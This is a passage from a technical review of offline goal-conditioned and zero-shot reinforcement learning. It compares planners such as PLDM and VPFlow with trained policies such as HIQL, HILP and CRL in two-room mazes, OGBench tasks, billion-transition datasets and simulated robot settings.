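The main test environment has two rooms separated by a wall with one door, and is shown as a 64-by-64-pixel image. The agent is a dot that starts in one room and has 200 steps to get within 1.4 pixels of a goal in the other. The standard dataset has 3 million transitions, in trajectories of 91 steps. In each trajectory, the agent starts at a random place and moves in roughly one randomly chosen direction. Sobal and colleagues call this good-quality data, but it contains no skilled behaviour. The agent's movement resembles the pink noise that worked best for the four-legged robot in the office.

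About 35% of these trajectories pass through the door. None do in a second dataset of the same size, so the agent has to join trajectories from the two rooms. The table gives the percentage of goals reached, with the spread over three training runs.

| Method | Good data | No recorded passage through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 ± 3.0 | 26.3 ± 13.8 |
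| GCIQL | 93.6 ± 0.9 | 22.0 ± 4.1 |
| CRL | 89.3 ± 1.2 | 14.7 ± 7.0 |
| GCBC | 86.0 ± 4.5 | 8.4 ± 3.7 |
| PLDM | 79.6 ± 4.4 | 34.4 ± 5.9 |

With good data, all the trained policies beat the planner, PLDM. Sobal and colleagues suspect that PLDM gains little from good trajectories because it learns only how the world responds to actions.

The planning cost, which sums the latent distance to the goal over the planned steps, may also be to blame. Suppose the goal is just behind the wall, 4 units away, and latent distance behaves like straight-line distance. If the agent stays put, its distance is 4 at every step. If it goes round by the door, the distances might be 5, 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0. Over three steps, the total is 12 for staying and 16 for the detour, so the planner stays. Over six steps, the total is 24 for staying and 20 for the detour, so it takes the detour. *Long-Horizon Planning with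 Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) gives the general condition that this kind of planning makes progress only if a smaller latent distance means the agent is nearer to the goal. Unlike PLDM's latent distances, HILP's are trained to count the steps around the wall.

The goal-conditioned methods collapse on the second dataset for a different reason. They train on pairs of a state and a goal from the same trajectory. No trajectory in this dataset contains states from both rooms, so the methods never train on a state in one room paired with a goal in the other.

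HILP's perfect score is harder to explain, since no recorded step links the rooms. Sobal and colleagues credit the structure of its latent space. That structure can only help if the network places positions on either side of the door close together and positions on either side of the wall far apart. The network might learn this difference from the recordings, which show the wall stopping the agent but may never show the doorway doing so.

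PLDM's second place is uncertain because its 8-point lead over HIQL is smaller than the 14 points by which HIQL's scores vary from run to run.

### Short, random and small recordings

Crossing from one bottom corner to the other takes about 90 steps. Sobal and colleagues shortened the trajectories to 64, 32 and finally 16 steps while keeping the total near 3 million transitions, so no single trajectory covered the longest trips. Many goal-conditioned methods failed on the shortest trajectories, again because distant goals were unfamiliar. Drawing training goals from other trajectories did not help. HILP and PLDM did much better, because HILP can learn directions in its latent space from short stretches and PLDM only needs data on the effects of single actions.

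Random movement has a similar effect. When the agent picks a new direction at every step, the two farthest points of a trajectory are about 10 pixels apart on average, compared with 28 in the good data. As the share of good data in a mix of the two approached zero, all the methods got worse, but HILP and PLDM declined the least.

This is consistent with the theory of passive data because every trajectory here starts at a random place, so even aimless movement covers both rooms. The equivalent in the combination lock would be starting each trajectory from a random position. A real robot usually starts from its charging station, and random commands from there would cover far less.

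PLDM did best when data were scarce. With a few thousand transitions (a few dozen trajectories), it reached almost half of its goals. HILP needed more data than the other trained policies, but reached every goal once it had enough. A plausible reason for the difference is that PLDM has to learn how actions change the position, which is simple in this world because the next position is the current position plus the action, unless a wall is in the way. HILP has to learn the travel time between every pair of places.

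### Running away instead of arriving

To test a new kind of task, Sobal and colleagues added a second agent that chases the first along the shortest path. The first agent succeeds if it stays at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. They reused the models from the good-data test without further training. For PLDM, they reversed the sign of the cost so that it searches for actions that lead far from the chaser. For HILP, they reversed the direction z. They could not test the goal-conditioned methods, which can only go to a state, not avoid one.

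PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a larger distance. The paper doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that running directly away can end in a corner. PLDM plans by comparing predicted outcomes, so it can move sideways when the straight path is blocked, whereas HILP has only one direction to follow.

This is weak evidence about structured rewards, because avoiding a point is goal-reaching with the sign of the cost flipped, which suits a planner whose cost is already a distance to a point. Rewarding the agent for keeping a certain speed would require some way to read speed from the latent state, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also did not use HILP's option to accept rewards through regression.

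### Mazes that were not in the data

The other environment is a set of mazes on a 4-by-4 grid, with half to three quarters of the cells open. The agent is a point with momentum, and each action is a push. The data consist of a million transitions from random pushes in 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts. Sobal and colleagues tested each method on 40 layouts that were not in its training data.

PLDM was the only method that generalised from five layouts. The others got worse as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes, measured by how many cells changed between wall and open floor. Every method succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when trained and tested on one fixed layout. The policies could therefore learn a maze from this kind of data, but they could not transfer what they had learned to a new one.

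A policy trained on five mazes can do well by memorising which way to go in each, but this does not help when the walls move. PLDM's model only has to predict whether the agent will move freely or hit something, which depends on what is next to the agent, and PLDM plans the route at test time. The travel times HILP learns are specific to each maze, and a single new wall changes many of them.

PLDM's network design probably helps too. In the mazes, its latent state is laid out as a 26-by-26 map, and its predictor computes each point of the next map from a 7-by-7 patch of the current one, so a collision rule learned in one corner applies everywhere. The trained policies used the networks from their published code with small changes, so part of PLDM's advantage may come from this design and not from planning.

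*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a follow-up partly by the same researchers, repeats the test at a larger scale, using 10-by-10 mazes with 25 training layouts and 20 new ones. It adds a second predictor that looks further ahead at each step. The planner uses this predictor to find a coarse route, and the first latent state predicted on that route becomes the subgoal for the ordinary model. The paper also tests this method on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. There the ordinary planner is DINO-WM, whose encoder is a frozen, pretrained vision network. The table shows success rates by distance to the goal, measured in grid cells for the mazes and time steps for Push-T.

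| Method | Maze, 5–8 | Maze, 9–12 | Maze, 13–16 | Push-T, 25 | Push-T, 50 | Push-T, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL | 85 | 40 | 33 | 40 | 25 | 7.5 |
| HIQL | 88 | 73 | 48 | 55 | 30 | 20 |
| HILP | 48 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 13 | 0 |
| One-level planner | 100 | 84 | 44 | 84 | 55 | 17 |
| Two-level planner | 100 | 95 | 83 | 89 | 78 | 61 |

PLDM, the one-level planner in the mazes, beats the policies at short and medium distances, which confirms the 2025 result, but HIQL is slightly ahead at the longest distances in both worlds. HIQL also does fairly well in new mazes after training on 25 layouts, so policies can transfer to some extent. HILP, which was perfect in the two rooms, is the worst method in the table.

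The second level removes most of the planner's weakness at long range. A single ordinary model has to chain many predictions, so its errors accumulate, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Predicting further ahead at each step reduces both problems. The coarse model also needs a compact code for each stretch of actions. Giving it the raw action sequence instead lowered success at the longest distances from 83 to 37 per cent.

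### How strong the case for planning is

Sobal and colleagues conclude that PLDM is the only method that is competitive in every setting, which overstates their results. PLDM came last on good data and reached 34 per cent of its goals in the door test, where HILP reached all of them. The claim holds best for new layouts, where PLDM had a clear lead that a later study has largely reproduced.

PLDM also had an advantage in tuning. In the two rooms, the researchers set its learning rate and five loss weights separately for each dataset, while every other method kept one configuration. With three training runs per result, small differences between methods are uncertain. HILP is the only zero-shot method in the study, so the results don't show how forward-backward representations or functional reward encoding would perform.

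Both worlds are deterministic, which makes prediction easier than it usually is. If a push sometimes sends a robot left and sometimes right, a model trained on squared error predicts the average, a place where the robot never ends up. HILP also assumes determinism. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to physical robots.

Planning is also slow. PLDM took 13.4 seconds to run a 200-step episode, about 100 times as long as GCIQL, which took 0.12 seconds. PLDM's 67 milliseconds per decision is acceptable for a slow vehicle but not for a robot that corrects its balance hundreds of times a second. One remedy is to train a network to produce the plan. *LeFlow* (2026) reports that such a network scored 6 to 27 points higher on four visual control tasks than a search with the same kind of world model.

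### Planning in harder environments

Work from 2026 has moved the contest to tasks with objects and robot arms, and the planners' advantage has mostly not survived the move intact. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, blame part of PLDM's trouble on its training. Its loss has seven terms that are hard to balance, and several of them fluctuate during training. Their own model, LeWM, has two, one for prediction and one that pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution to prevent collapse. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) gives success rates for both planners and for trained policies:

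| Method | Two rooms | Push-T | Robot arm moving a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 100 | 74 | 78 |
| GCIQL | 100 | 24 | 62 |
| PLDM | 95 | 74 | 66 |
| LeWM | 86 | 92 | 66 |

Behaviour cloning matched or beat PLDM on all three tasks. LeWM clearly won on Push-T but nowhere else.

These benchmarks are fairly easy. In the usual protocol, the goal is only 25 steps away. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026), doubling the goal distance lowered PLDM's average over four tasks from 79.5 to 52.5 per cent, and its score on one task from 78 to 20. Even random policies score fairly well on the two-room and cube tasks, so *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) uses stricter versions of them.

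In the hardest test so far, *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) ran PLDM, LeWM and a third planner, TD-MPC2, on 13 OGBench datasets with camera images. All three scored zero on 12 of the 13. The test was not quite fair to PLDM, because *VPFlow* left out the term that recovers actions from latent states and replanned only every 25 steps, whereas PLDM had replanned at every step in the two-room environment. But TD-MPC2 also failed, even though it received extra reward information from the simulator.

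Hu and Xu argue that a model should be trained to predict values accurately rather than the next latent state. If the recorded agent reached a goal d steps later, the return for that goal depends only on d. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount of 0.99, a goal 50 steps away gives a return of −39.5. Their method, VPFlow, trains its model so that the value read from a predicted latent state matches this return, without requiring the predicted state to match the encoder's output. Adding that requirement made the predicted states far more accurate but lowered success on one manipulation dataset from 78 to 28 per cent.

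VPFlow also changes what the planner searches. It trains a policy that turns random noise into 16 actions resembling the recorded ones, and it searches over the noise, so every candidate plan stays close to the data. The table shows why this matters, averaged over all 30 datasets in the study:

| How the agent chooses its actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The policy alone, without search | 28.0 |
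| A standard search over the actions themselves | 10.0 |
| A standard search over the noise | 40.2 |
| VPFlow's search over the noise | 52.1 |

Unrestricted search over actions did worse than no search because it finds actions whose predicted value is wrongly high. This is value overestimation at test time. A planner that learns from a fixed dataset therefore needs conservatism, as a Q-learner does. In the two-room environment, PLDM may have avoided this problem because every action is a short displacement and the data cover nearly all of them.

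VPFlow averaged 63.2 per cent success on the 17 datasets with state measurements, compared with 32.9 for the best of five trained policies. On the 13 datasets with images, it averaged 37.6 against 27.5. The comparison somewhat favours VPFlow, because Hu and Xu chose the search settings for each dataset by its success rate and left out HIQL. On the largest maze with images, CRL reached 47 per cent and VPFlow 10. All 30 datasets are OGBench's "navigate" or "play" recordings, with none of the "explore" or "stitch" kind. The omission matters because VPFlow's values count the steps the recorded agent took, which can be many more than necessary if the agent was wandering.

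The planners lose some of their lead when HIQL is included. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) compared methods on OGBench, where a new planner averaged 60 per cent success and HIQL 71. Another planner, ALPS, had the highest success in four of the five environments. It did well over long distances because it grouped states into clusters and searched a graph of them for a route, using the learned model only to get from one subgoal to the next.

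## Reaching distant goals on OGBench

Many recent comparisons between planners, zero-shot methods and goal-conditioned policies use OGBench, a 2024 benchmark with 85 datasets in eight types of environment. The datasets have no rewards or task labels, and every main task is to reach a given state in as few steps as possible. A point, an ant and a humanoid cross mazes, the ant also dribbles a ball, and a robot arm moves cubes, opens drawers or presses buttons. The benchmark also includes a drawing game.

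Earlier work on goal-reaching often used D4RL's ant mazes, each of which has one fixed start and one fixed goal. *OGBench* shows that testing on a single goal can be misleading. On D4RL's two datasets for the large maze, GCIQL reached the goal 64 and 55 per cent of the time, while QRL, which learns travel distances that can differ by direction, reached it 37 and 38 per cent of the time. With five start-and-goal pairs in the same maze, and new datasets, QRL reached 75 per cent and GCIQL 34. HIQL scored 87 per cent on both D4RL datasets, which leaves new methods little room to improve. D4RL remains a standard test for learning one task from data, but it is a poor test of generality.

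OGBench averages success over five start-and-goal pairs per environment. Each trained policy makes 50 attempts per pair at each of the last three checks during training, or 750 attempts in all. Averaging these checks is stricter than reporting only the best one, as Jeen and colleagues did. Success depends only on the agent's position in the mazes and on the objects' positions and settings in the robot arm tasks, so a policy does not have to match every joint angle in the goal state.

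### Who produced the recordings

Each dataset type is named for how the recorded agent behaved. The sizes below are for the ant and the simpler robot-arm tasks.

| Type | How the agent behaved | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | A trained walker went to one random place in the maze after another | 1 million transitions, in trajectories of 1,000 steps |
| Stitch | The walker made single trips of at most four maze cells | 1 million, in trajectories of 200 steps |
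| Explore | The walker received a new random direction every 10 steps, with heavy noise | 5 million, in trajectories of 500 steps |
| Play | A scripted arm handled random objects, with noise that changed slowly | 1 million, in trajectories of 1,000 steps |
| Noisy | A scripted arm that corrected itself at every step did the same, with independent noise of varying strength | 1 million, in trajectories of 1,000 steps |

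These recordings are non-expert only in the limited sense that nobody was demonstrating the test tasks. The ant had learned to walk through 400,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards, and the humanoid had trained for 40 million steps. Even the "explore" recordings come from an ant that can walk but has no goal to reach, although noise five times as strong as in the other ant recordings partly hides its skill. ExORL's explorers had no such training. In OGBench, only the drawing game uses data from a script that draws random shapes.

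### Turning later states into goals

Training a goal-conditioned policy requires examples of how to get from one state to another, and the recordings provide these without labels. If the ant passed through state s at step 200 and state g at step 300, the actions in between are an example of how to get from s to g, whatever the ant was trying to do. A trajectory of 1,000 states contains 499,500 pairs of an earlier and a later state, so a million transitions provide about 500 million examples.

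To train the value function, OGBench's reference methods draw a goal for each stored transition. Most of them use the same mixture of goals as functional reward encoding, which includes later states from the same trajectory, random states and the current state. A later state is a random number of steps ahead, averaging 100 with a discount of 0.99, or fewer if the trajectory ends first.

The reward is 0 if the current state is the goal and −1 otherwise. Two continuous states are almost never identical, so in practice only goals set to the current state produce a reward of 0, and these mark where every route ends. Goals taken from later states in the same trajectory are ones the agent certainly reached. Random goals allow value to pass from one trajectory to another, which stitching requires.

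Policy training uses a different mixture of goals. For the "navigate", "play" and "noisy" data, the designers usually got better results by drawing goals only from later states in the same trajectory. This surprised them because the button puzzles require combinations of presses that no single trajectory contains, so the policy has to generalise to pairs of states and goals on which it never trained. For "stitch" data, half of the policy's goals are random states, and for "explore" data all of them are.

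### From "navigate" to "stitch" to "explore"

The ant mazes allow a direct comparison of different recordings, because the body, the maze and the test goals stay the same. The table gives the percentage of goals reached. GCIVL is a variant of GCIQL that learns the values of states but not of actions.

| Maze and data | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, navigate | 29 | 72 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
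| Medium, stitch | 45 | 44 | 29 | 59 | 53 | 94 |
| Medium, explore | 2 | 19 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 37 |
| Large, navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Large, stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Large, explore | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

CRL's success rate falls the most between the "navigate" and "stitch" datasets, from 83 to 11 per cent in the large maze. CRL estimates how likely the recorded agent was to go from one state to another, and no agent in the "stitch" data crossed the maze. HIQL can pass value estimates from one trajectory to another, and it keeps most of its success in the medium and large mazes. In the giant maze, which is twice the size of the large one, its success rate falls from 65 per cent on "navigate" to 2 per cent on "stitch".

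Behaviour cloning did better with "stitch" data than with "navigate" data in the medium maze. A likely reason is that a "navigate" trajectory visits several places in turn, so it may reach a later state by a long detour, which the cloned policy copies. The short trips in the "stitch" data are more direct.

Scores fall much further on the "explore" datasets, even though these have five times as many transitions. An ant that changes direction every 10 steps chooses 50 directions in a trajectory. These random moves largely cancel out, so it typically ends up only about as far from its start as 70 steps of straight walking would take it. A method therefore has to assemble nearly every route across the maze from many short, indirect pieces. With camera images as input, all six methods scored zero on the medium and large "explore" mazes.

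These results suggest that high coverage alone is not enough. The designers describe the "explore" data as extremely low in quality but high in coverage, and methods that had nearly solved a maze with "navigate" data failed on the same maze with "explore" data. But forward-backward representations averaged 52 per cent on "explore" recordings in the 2025 tests by Bagatella and colleagues, more than any of these six methods reached on any "explore" maze.

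The effect also depends on the agent's body. In the large point maze, QRL scored 86 per cent with "navigate" data and 84 per cent with "stitch" data, while HIQL fell from 58 to 13 per cent. QRL's distances obey the triangle inequality by construction, which may help it join short trips, but it did not have the same advantage with the ant or the humanoid.

### From "play" to "noisy"

For the robot arm, making the data noisier helps with some tasks and hurts on others:

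| Task | GCIQL, play | GCIQL, noisy | GCIVL, play | GCIVL, noisy | HIQL, play | HIQL, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 68 | 99 | 53 | 71 | 15 | 41 |
| Two cubes | 40 | 23 | 36 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube, drawer and window | 51 | 26 | 42 | 26 | 38 | 25 |
| Puzzle with 9 buttons | 95 | 94 | 6 | 42 | 12 | 51 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 12 | 18 | 10 | 17 | 3 | 2 |

The designers also varied the amount of noise on the one-cube task. The success rate was 99 per cent with the right amount of noise and 6 per cent with none, even though every movement recorded without noise was close to ideal. A script that never errs approaches the cube in nearly the same way every time, so the data contain no examples of recovering from a slightly wrong position and no bad actions to compare with the good ones. The designers conclude that people who collect data for goal-reaching may need to prioritize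 coverage well above skill.

That advice does not hold in the middle rows of the table. With two cubes, or with a cube, a drawer and a window, all three methods did better on the tidier "play" data. Noise probably spoils more of the recorded grasps, so a dataset of the same size contains fewer complete movements. How much noise helps seems to depend on how many movements the task requires in sequence.

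### A billion transitions

OGBench's datasets have 1 to 5 million transitions, so its hardest tasks might simply need more data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with datasets of up to a billion transitions. For the robot arm, a billion transitions is about a million trajectories and 10 million separate movements, at least as many as in one of the largest real robotics datasets.

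They chose four tasks: the humanoid in the giant maze, button puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and a new task with eight cubes. To remove other sources of difficulty, they gave the agent exact measurements instead of images, limited each goal to the relevant information, such as a position in the maze, and dropped test goals that might require the agent to go beyond the data. Data from the same scripts had enough coverage for near-perfect results on versions with fewer objects.

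Four standard methods (an expressive form of behaviour cloning, IQL, CRL and SAC+BC, a relative of TD3+BC) were trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with eight cubes. Their scores often levelled off far below 100 per cent. On easier tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, they generally improved with more data.

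*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports scores that can be roughly compared with OGBench's original results. The two papers may differ in networks, training lengths and the form of the goals, so the extra data may not explain all of the change in scores.

| Task | Transitions | IQL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 4 million | 0 | 3 | 12 |
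| Humanoid, giant maze | 1 billion | 3 | 62 | 25 |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 3 million | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 1 billion | 20 | 1 | 12 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 5 million | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 1 billion | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| Four cubes | 5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four cubes | 100 million | 41 | 22 | 62 |

On the puzzles, 200 to 300 times as much data added at most 8 points. The four-cube task went from impossible to partly solved with 20 times as much data. CRL improved greatly in the humanoid maze, though its result there varied by 42 points between runs.

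Park and colleagues looked for simpler explanations. They enlarged the networks 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. They also tried transformers, more Q-networks, different learning rates and five times as much training. Some of these changes helped in the humanoid maze, but none worked on all four tasks.

### Why errors grow with distance

Park and colleagues' preferred explanation is the horizon, the number of steps between the agent and its goal. Each Bellman update relies on the network's own estimate for the next state, so small errors can add up over a long chain of updates.

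They tested this with longer combination locks, with 256 to 4,096 positions, in which a wrong press sends the agent back to the start instead of jamming the lock. The agent receives −1 per press until it reaches the end. Random data failed in the 20-move lock because it almost never reached the later positions, but here the data contained every press at every position equally often.

The ordinary one-step learner updated one position at a time. The other used an n-step return with n = 64, adding up 64 recorded rewards before relying on an estimate. As the lock grew longer, the one-step learner's success fell faster. Both learners satisfied their own update rules about equally well, but the one-step learner's Q-values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

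Suppose each update adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, and the lock has 512 positions. The error at the start of the lock is about 5 after 512 one-step updates, but 0.08 after eight 64-step updates. The right press there is worth 1 more than the wrong one, because the wrong one wastes a step. An error of 5 can hide that difference unless it is the same for both presses.

The n-step learner's data, however, came in segments of 64 presses that were either all correct or all wrong. An agent pressing at random would produce 64 correct presses in a row about once in 18 billion billion attempts. The experiment fairly compares the best that each learner could do, as it was meant to, but the n-step learner's advantage depended on data with long runs of correct presses.

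Distance also makes it harder to choose an action, even when the values are exact. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount of 0.995, which OGBench uses for the giant mazes, moving one step closer to a goal 1,000 steps away raises the value by only 0.0067, on a scale from −200 to 0. HIQL avoids such fine comparisons. In the ant mazes, its upper policy compares states 25 steps apart, whose values differ by about 0.18, and its lower policy only has to reach the chosen subgoal.

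Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Advantage Fields*, also work on comparing actions, in a different way. Their method writes the value of state s for goal g as ψ(s) · φ(g), where ψ and φ are learned lists of numbers. The value gained by an action that leads to s′, leaving out the reward for that step, is then

φ(g) · [γψ(s′) − ψ(s)].

A separate network learns to predict the part in brackets from the state and the action. If φ(g) is (3, 1), two actions with predicted effects of (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2) score 0.3 and 0.2. The policy clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

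In one example from Zemtsov and colleagues, an arm had to place a cube at a target. Near the cube, their method's preferred directions pointed to the cube, which the arm had to grasp first, while those of a strong two-level method pointed to the target. They report better aggregate scores on 20 OGBench tasks, both with a single policy and with two levels. Their method still gets its preferred directions from a learned value function, and they note that an error in that function can reverse the ranking of actions.

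### Shortening the horizon

Park and colleagues shortened the horizon in two ways. N-step returns reduce the number of value estimates that are chained together, and a two-level policy reduces the distance over which each level has to choose. N-step returns substantially improved results on many tasks, while on the eight-cube task it was hard to score above zero without a two-level policy.

Their method, SHARSA, combines the two. Its upper policy proposes several subgoals that resemble states the recorded agent reached n steps later. SHARSA picks the best one using a value function trained with n-step returns, and a lower policy trained by behavioral cloning then directs the agent toward it. Of the methods they tested, only SHARSA, including a variant that also ranks actions by value, had non-trivial scores on all four tasks.

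In 2026 Jeon and Lee went further with DCRL, short for divide-and-conquer reinforcement learning. It cuts a recorded stretch in half, then cuts the halves, until only single steps remain. If w is the midpoint of a recorded route from s to g, the number of steps from s to g is the number from s to w plus the number from w to g. Values that shrink by a factor of γ per step therefore multiply:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) · V(w, g).

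DCRL learns the short pieces before the long ones that depend on them. A 512-step piece needs nine levels of halving, compared with 511 links in a chain of one-step updates. Learning the long pieces first lowered success in the giant humanoid maze from 93 to 18 per cent.

Halving a recorded route gives the length of that route, which may be much longer than necessary. DCRL therefore adds a loss with n-step returns and random goals to find shorter routes across trajectories. On ten ordinary OGBench environments, it averaged 68 per cent, compared with 45 per cent without this loss and 39 per cent without the halving.

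Jeon and Lee compared 14 methods on the large datasets. The table shows four of them, starting with ordinary one-step updates:

| Task | One-step updates | N-step updates | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 78 | 42 | 93 |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 19 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 13 | 53 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
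| Average | 11 | 49 | 55 | 64 |

Changing only the number of recorded rewards in each update raised the average from 11 to 49, so standard methods were failing to use information already in the data. On the cube tasks, however, N-step updates made almost no difference, and SHARSA beat DCRL, although moving four cubes takes fewer steps than crossing the giant maze. Jeon and Lee conclude that the horizon is not the only source of difficulty. On CALVIN, another robot-arm simulation, where the dataset has only 1,239 trajectories, DCRL completed four subtasks in a row in 8 per cent of attempts, compared with 3 per cent for the best other method.

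Park and colleagues say that n-step methods, including SHARSA, implicitly assume that the recordings are nearly optimal over short stretches, so the gains may not hold for non-expert data. Like VPFlow, these methods count any detour the recorded agent made as part of the distance. DCRL has the same limitation. It did best on two long tasks when n was at least 25, and with n at 1 or 5 it was no better than ordinary n-step updates.

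All the billion-transition datasets come from scripts or trained walkers that execute each movement competently but choose movements at random. This may be a fair model of a large log of people or robots doing other things, but it is not a model of an agent whose individual movements are also random. The experiments don't show how many "explore" transitions it would take to cross the giant maze, and the methods that gained most from scale also rely most on short stretches of competent movement.

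### What OGBench leaves out

Every main task in OGBench is to reach a goal, and an episode ends as soon as the agent arrives, so the benchmark does not test whether a policy can keep a speed, follow a loop or avoid an area. The physics is also the same in training and testing, there are no unfamiliar objects, and OGBench does not repeat Sobal and colleagues' test with new maze layouts. A method that cannot accept a reward function could still lead on every OGBench dataset.

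Many papers use the benchmark's 410 single-task variants, which are further from reward-free learning and turn each goal into a separate task with relabelled data. For the robot arm, the reward is minus the number of unfinished subtasks, so in the 24-button puzzle it can be any whole number from −24 to 0. A learner on the main benchmark receives only −1 or 0, which doesn't show whether it is getting closer to the goal.

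*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, from May 2026, says that earlier studies commonly used a set of 50 of these tasks in ten environments. Good scores on them are evidence that an algorithm can learn a strong policy from data collected for no particular task, once someone has written the reward. Because each task gets its own training run, the scores don't measure whether one trained model can handle rewards it has never seen.

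## Evidence from robots and other realistic settings

Apart from a four-legged robot in an office, almost every agent described so far learned in a simulator, usually from recordings of a single body. A robotics laboratory's recordings are messier, because they come from several machines, include many failed attempts and have no reward labels. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Zhao, Scannell and colleagues built a simulated dataset with these features and tested whether it speeds up the learning of new tasks. This problem is easier than zero-shot RL, because the agent then practises each test task and receives its rewards.

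### A head start from mixed recordings

The dataset has 60,000 trajectories, or about 10 million transitions, from six bodies. Curiosity-driven agents with no task collected 10,000 of the trajectories, using five bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. The other 50,000 come from Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. Zhao and colleagues collected these by running trained agents with random noise added to their actions, so the trajectories include successes, partial successes and failures.

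The recordings were used to train a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see next from its past camera images and actions. A single model covers all the bodies in a benchmark. When a body has fewer joints, the unused places in the action input are filled with zeros. As the agent practises a task, it also learns to predict the reward, and it improves its policy on trajectories that the world model generates from states the agent has visited.

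Simply continuing to train this model failed to speed up learning on many tasks. Zhao and colleagues examined one of them, Shelf Place, and found that the agent's early experience looked very different from the recordings. This mismatch hurts learning in three ways. The model predicts badly in situations unlike those it was trained on. Further training on a narrow range of situations makes it forget what it learned from the recordings. Imagined trajectories also start where the agent has been, so an agent that never gets near the shelf cannot practise the end of the task even in imagination.

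The first remedy, experience rehearsal, brings back into training the recorded trajectories whose first images are most similar to the first image of the new task. These trajectories keep the world model accurate and supply better starting points for imagination. They need no rewards because the method does not learn Q-values from them directly.

The other remedy, execution guidance, clones a policy from the retrieved trajectories and lets it control the agent for a random stretch of some episodes. This steers the agent toward situations the model already predicts well. A theorem in the paper guarantees an improvement only if the cloned policy outperforms the learner's, which is most likely early in training.

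The table compares the full method with DreamerV3 and DrQ-v2, two standard algorithms that learn each task from scratch. All three learned from camera images. Meta-World figures are success rates in per cent, and Control Suite figures are average returns.

| Benchmark | Full method, 150,000 steps | DreamerV3, 150,000 steps | DrQ-v2, 150,000 steps | DreamerV3, longer training | DrQ-v2, longer training |
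|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 50 tasks | 75 | 36 | 43 | 66 (1 million) | 75 (1 million) |
| Control Suite, 22 tasks | 618 | 321 | 226 | 542 (500,000) | 372 (500,000) |

The recordings saved hundreds of thousands of practice steps. On Shelf Place, the full method succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while both rivals had not succeeded once after 150,000 steps. But DreamerV3 scored higher on Cheetah Run, with 621 against 544, and no method ever succeeded at Disassemble.

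Pre-training alone worked well on Walker Run, where the recordings came from exploring agents, but not on the Meta-World tasks, where the recordings were less varied. This fits the ExORL results.

The benchmark's Control Suite half provides better evidence about non-expert data than its Meta-World half. The Meta-World recordings come from agents attempting the same 50 tasks used in the tests, so the search can find noisy attempts at the right task. In three of the four tasks that Zhao and colleagues checked, all of the 500 most similar trajectories were relevant. Using this data is close to learning from poor demonstrations, although imitation learning alone did badly on it. The Control Suite recordings were collected without a task, and there the method scored 856 on Quadruped Walk, compared with 145 for DreamerV3.

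It is also unclear how much the relevance of the retrieved trajectories matters. Zhao and colleagues replaced up to 100 per cent of these trajectories with unrelated ones on three manipulation tasks and report that the method remained robust.

Recorded data can be reused across a series of tasks. A Quadruped learned to stand, walk, run, jump, roll and roll fast, with 300,000 steps for each task, while reusing all its earlier experience. PackNet, an older method that protects the parts of a network used for earlier skills, earned 20 to 60 per cent as much reward.

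All of these results come from simulation, and the recordings came from the same simulators as the tests. Zhao and colleagues say their method cannot yet use recordings from unrelated settings and still has difficulty with new bodies.

### Exploring in simulation, then walking on hardware

Hu and colleagues' exploration method, which sends a four-legged robot towards speeds or body angles it has rarely reached, has produced policies that work on a physical robot. The zero-shot learner collected all its data itself in a simulator.

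The method chooses where to explore by sampling a recorded state and using that state's B vector as the task vector for the next stretch of exploration. Each state's weight is 1 divided by the square of its density, which is how common its speed is in the data. If the robot has moved at 0.5 metres per second ten times as often as at 1.5, each state at the higher speed gets 100 times the weight. There are only a tenth as many of these states, so the method picks the higher speed about ten times as often. Four out of five exploration policies are chosen this way, and the rest use random task vectors.

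Exploration alone was not enough to produce policies for the robot. Policies trained with random task vectors dragged their feet, so they could not be used on it. Adding a reward for natural movement reduced the dragging, but with random exploration it made the data even less varied, probably because the robot can easily avoid dragging its feet by standing still. Only combining this reward with deliberate exploration produced both good gaits and high speeds.

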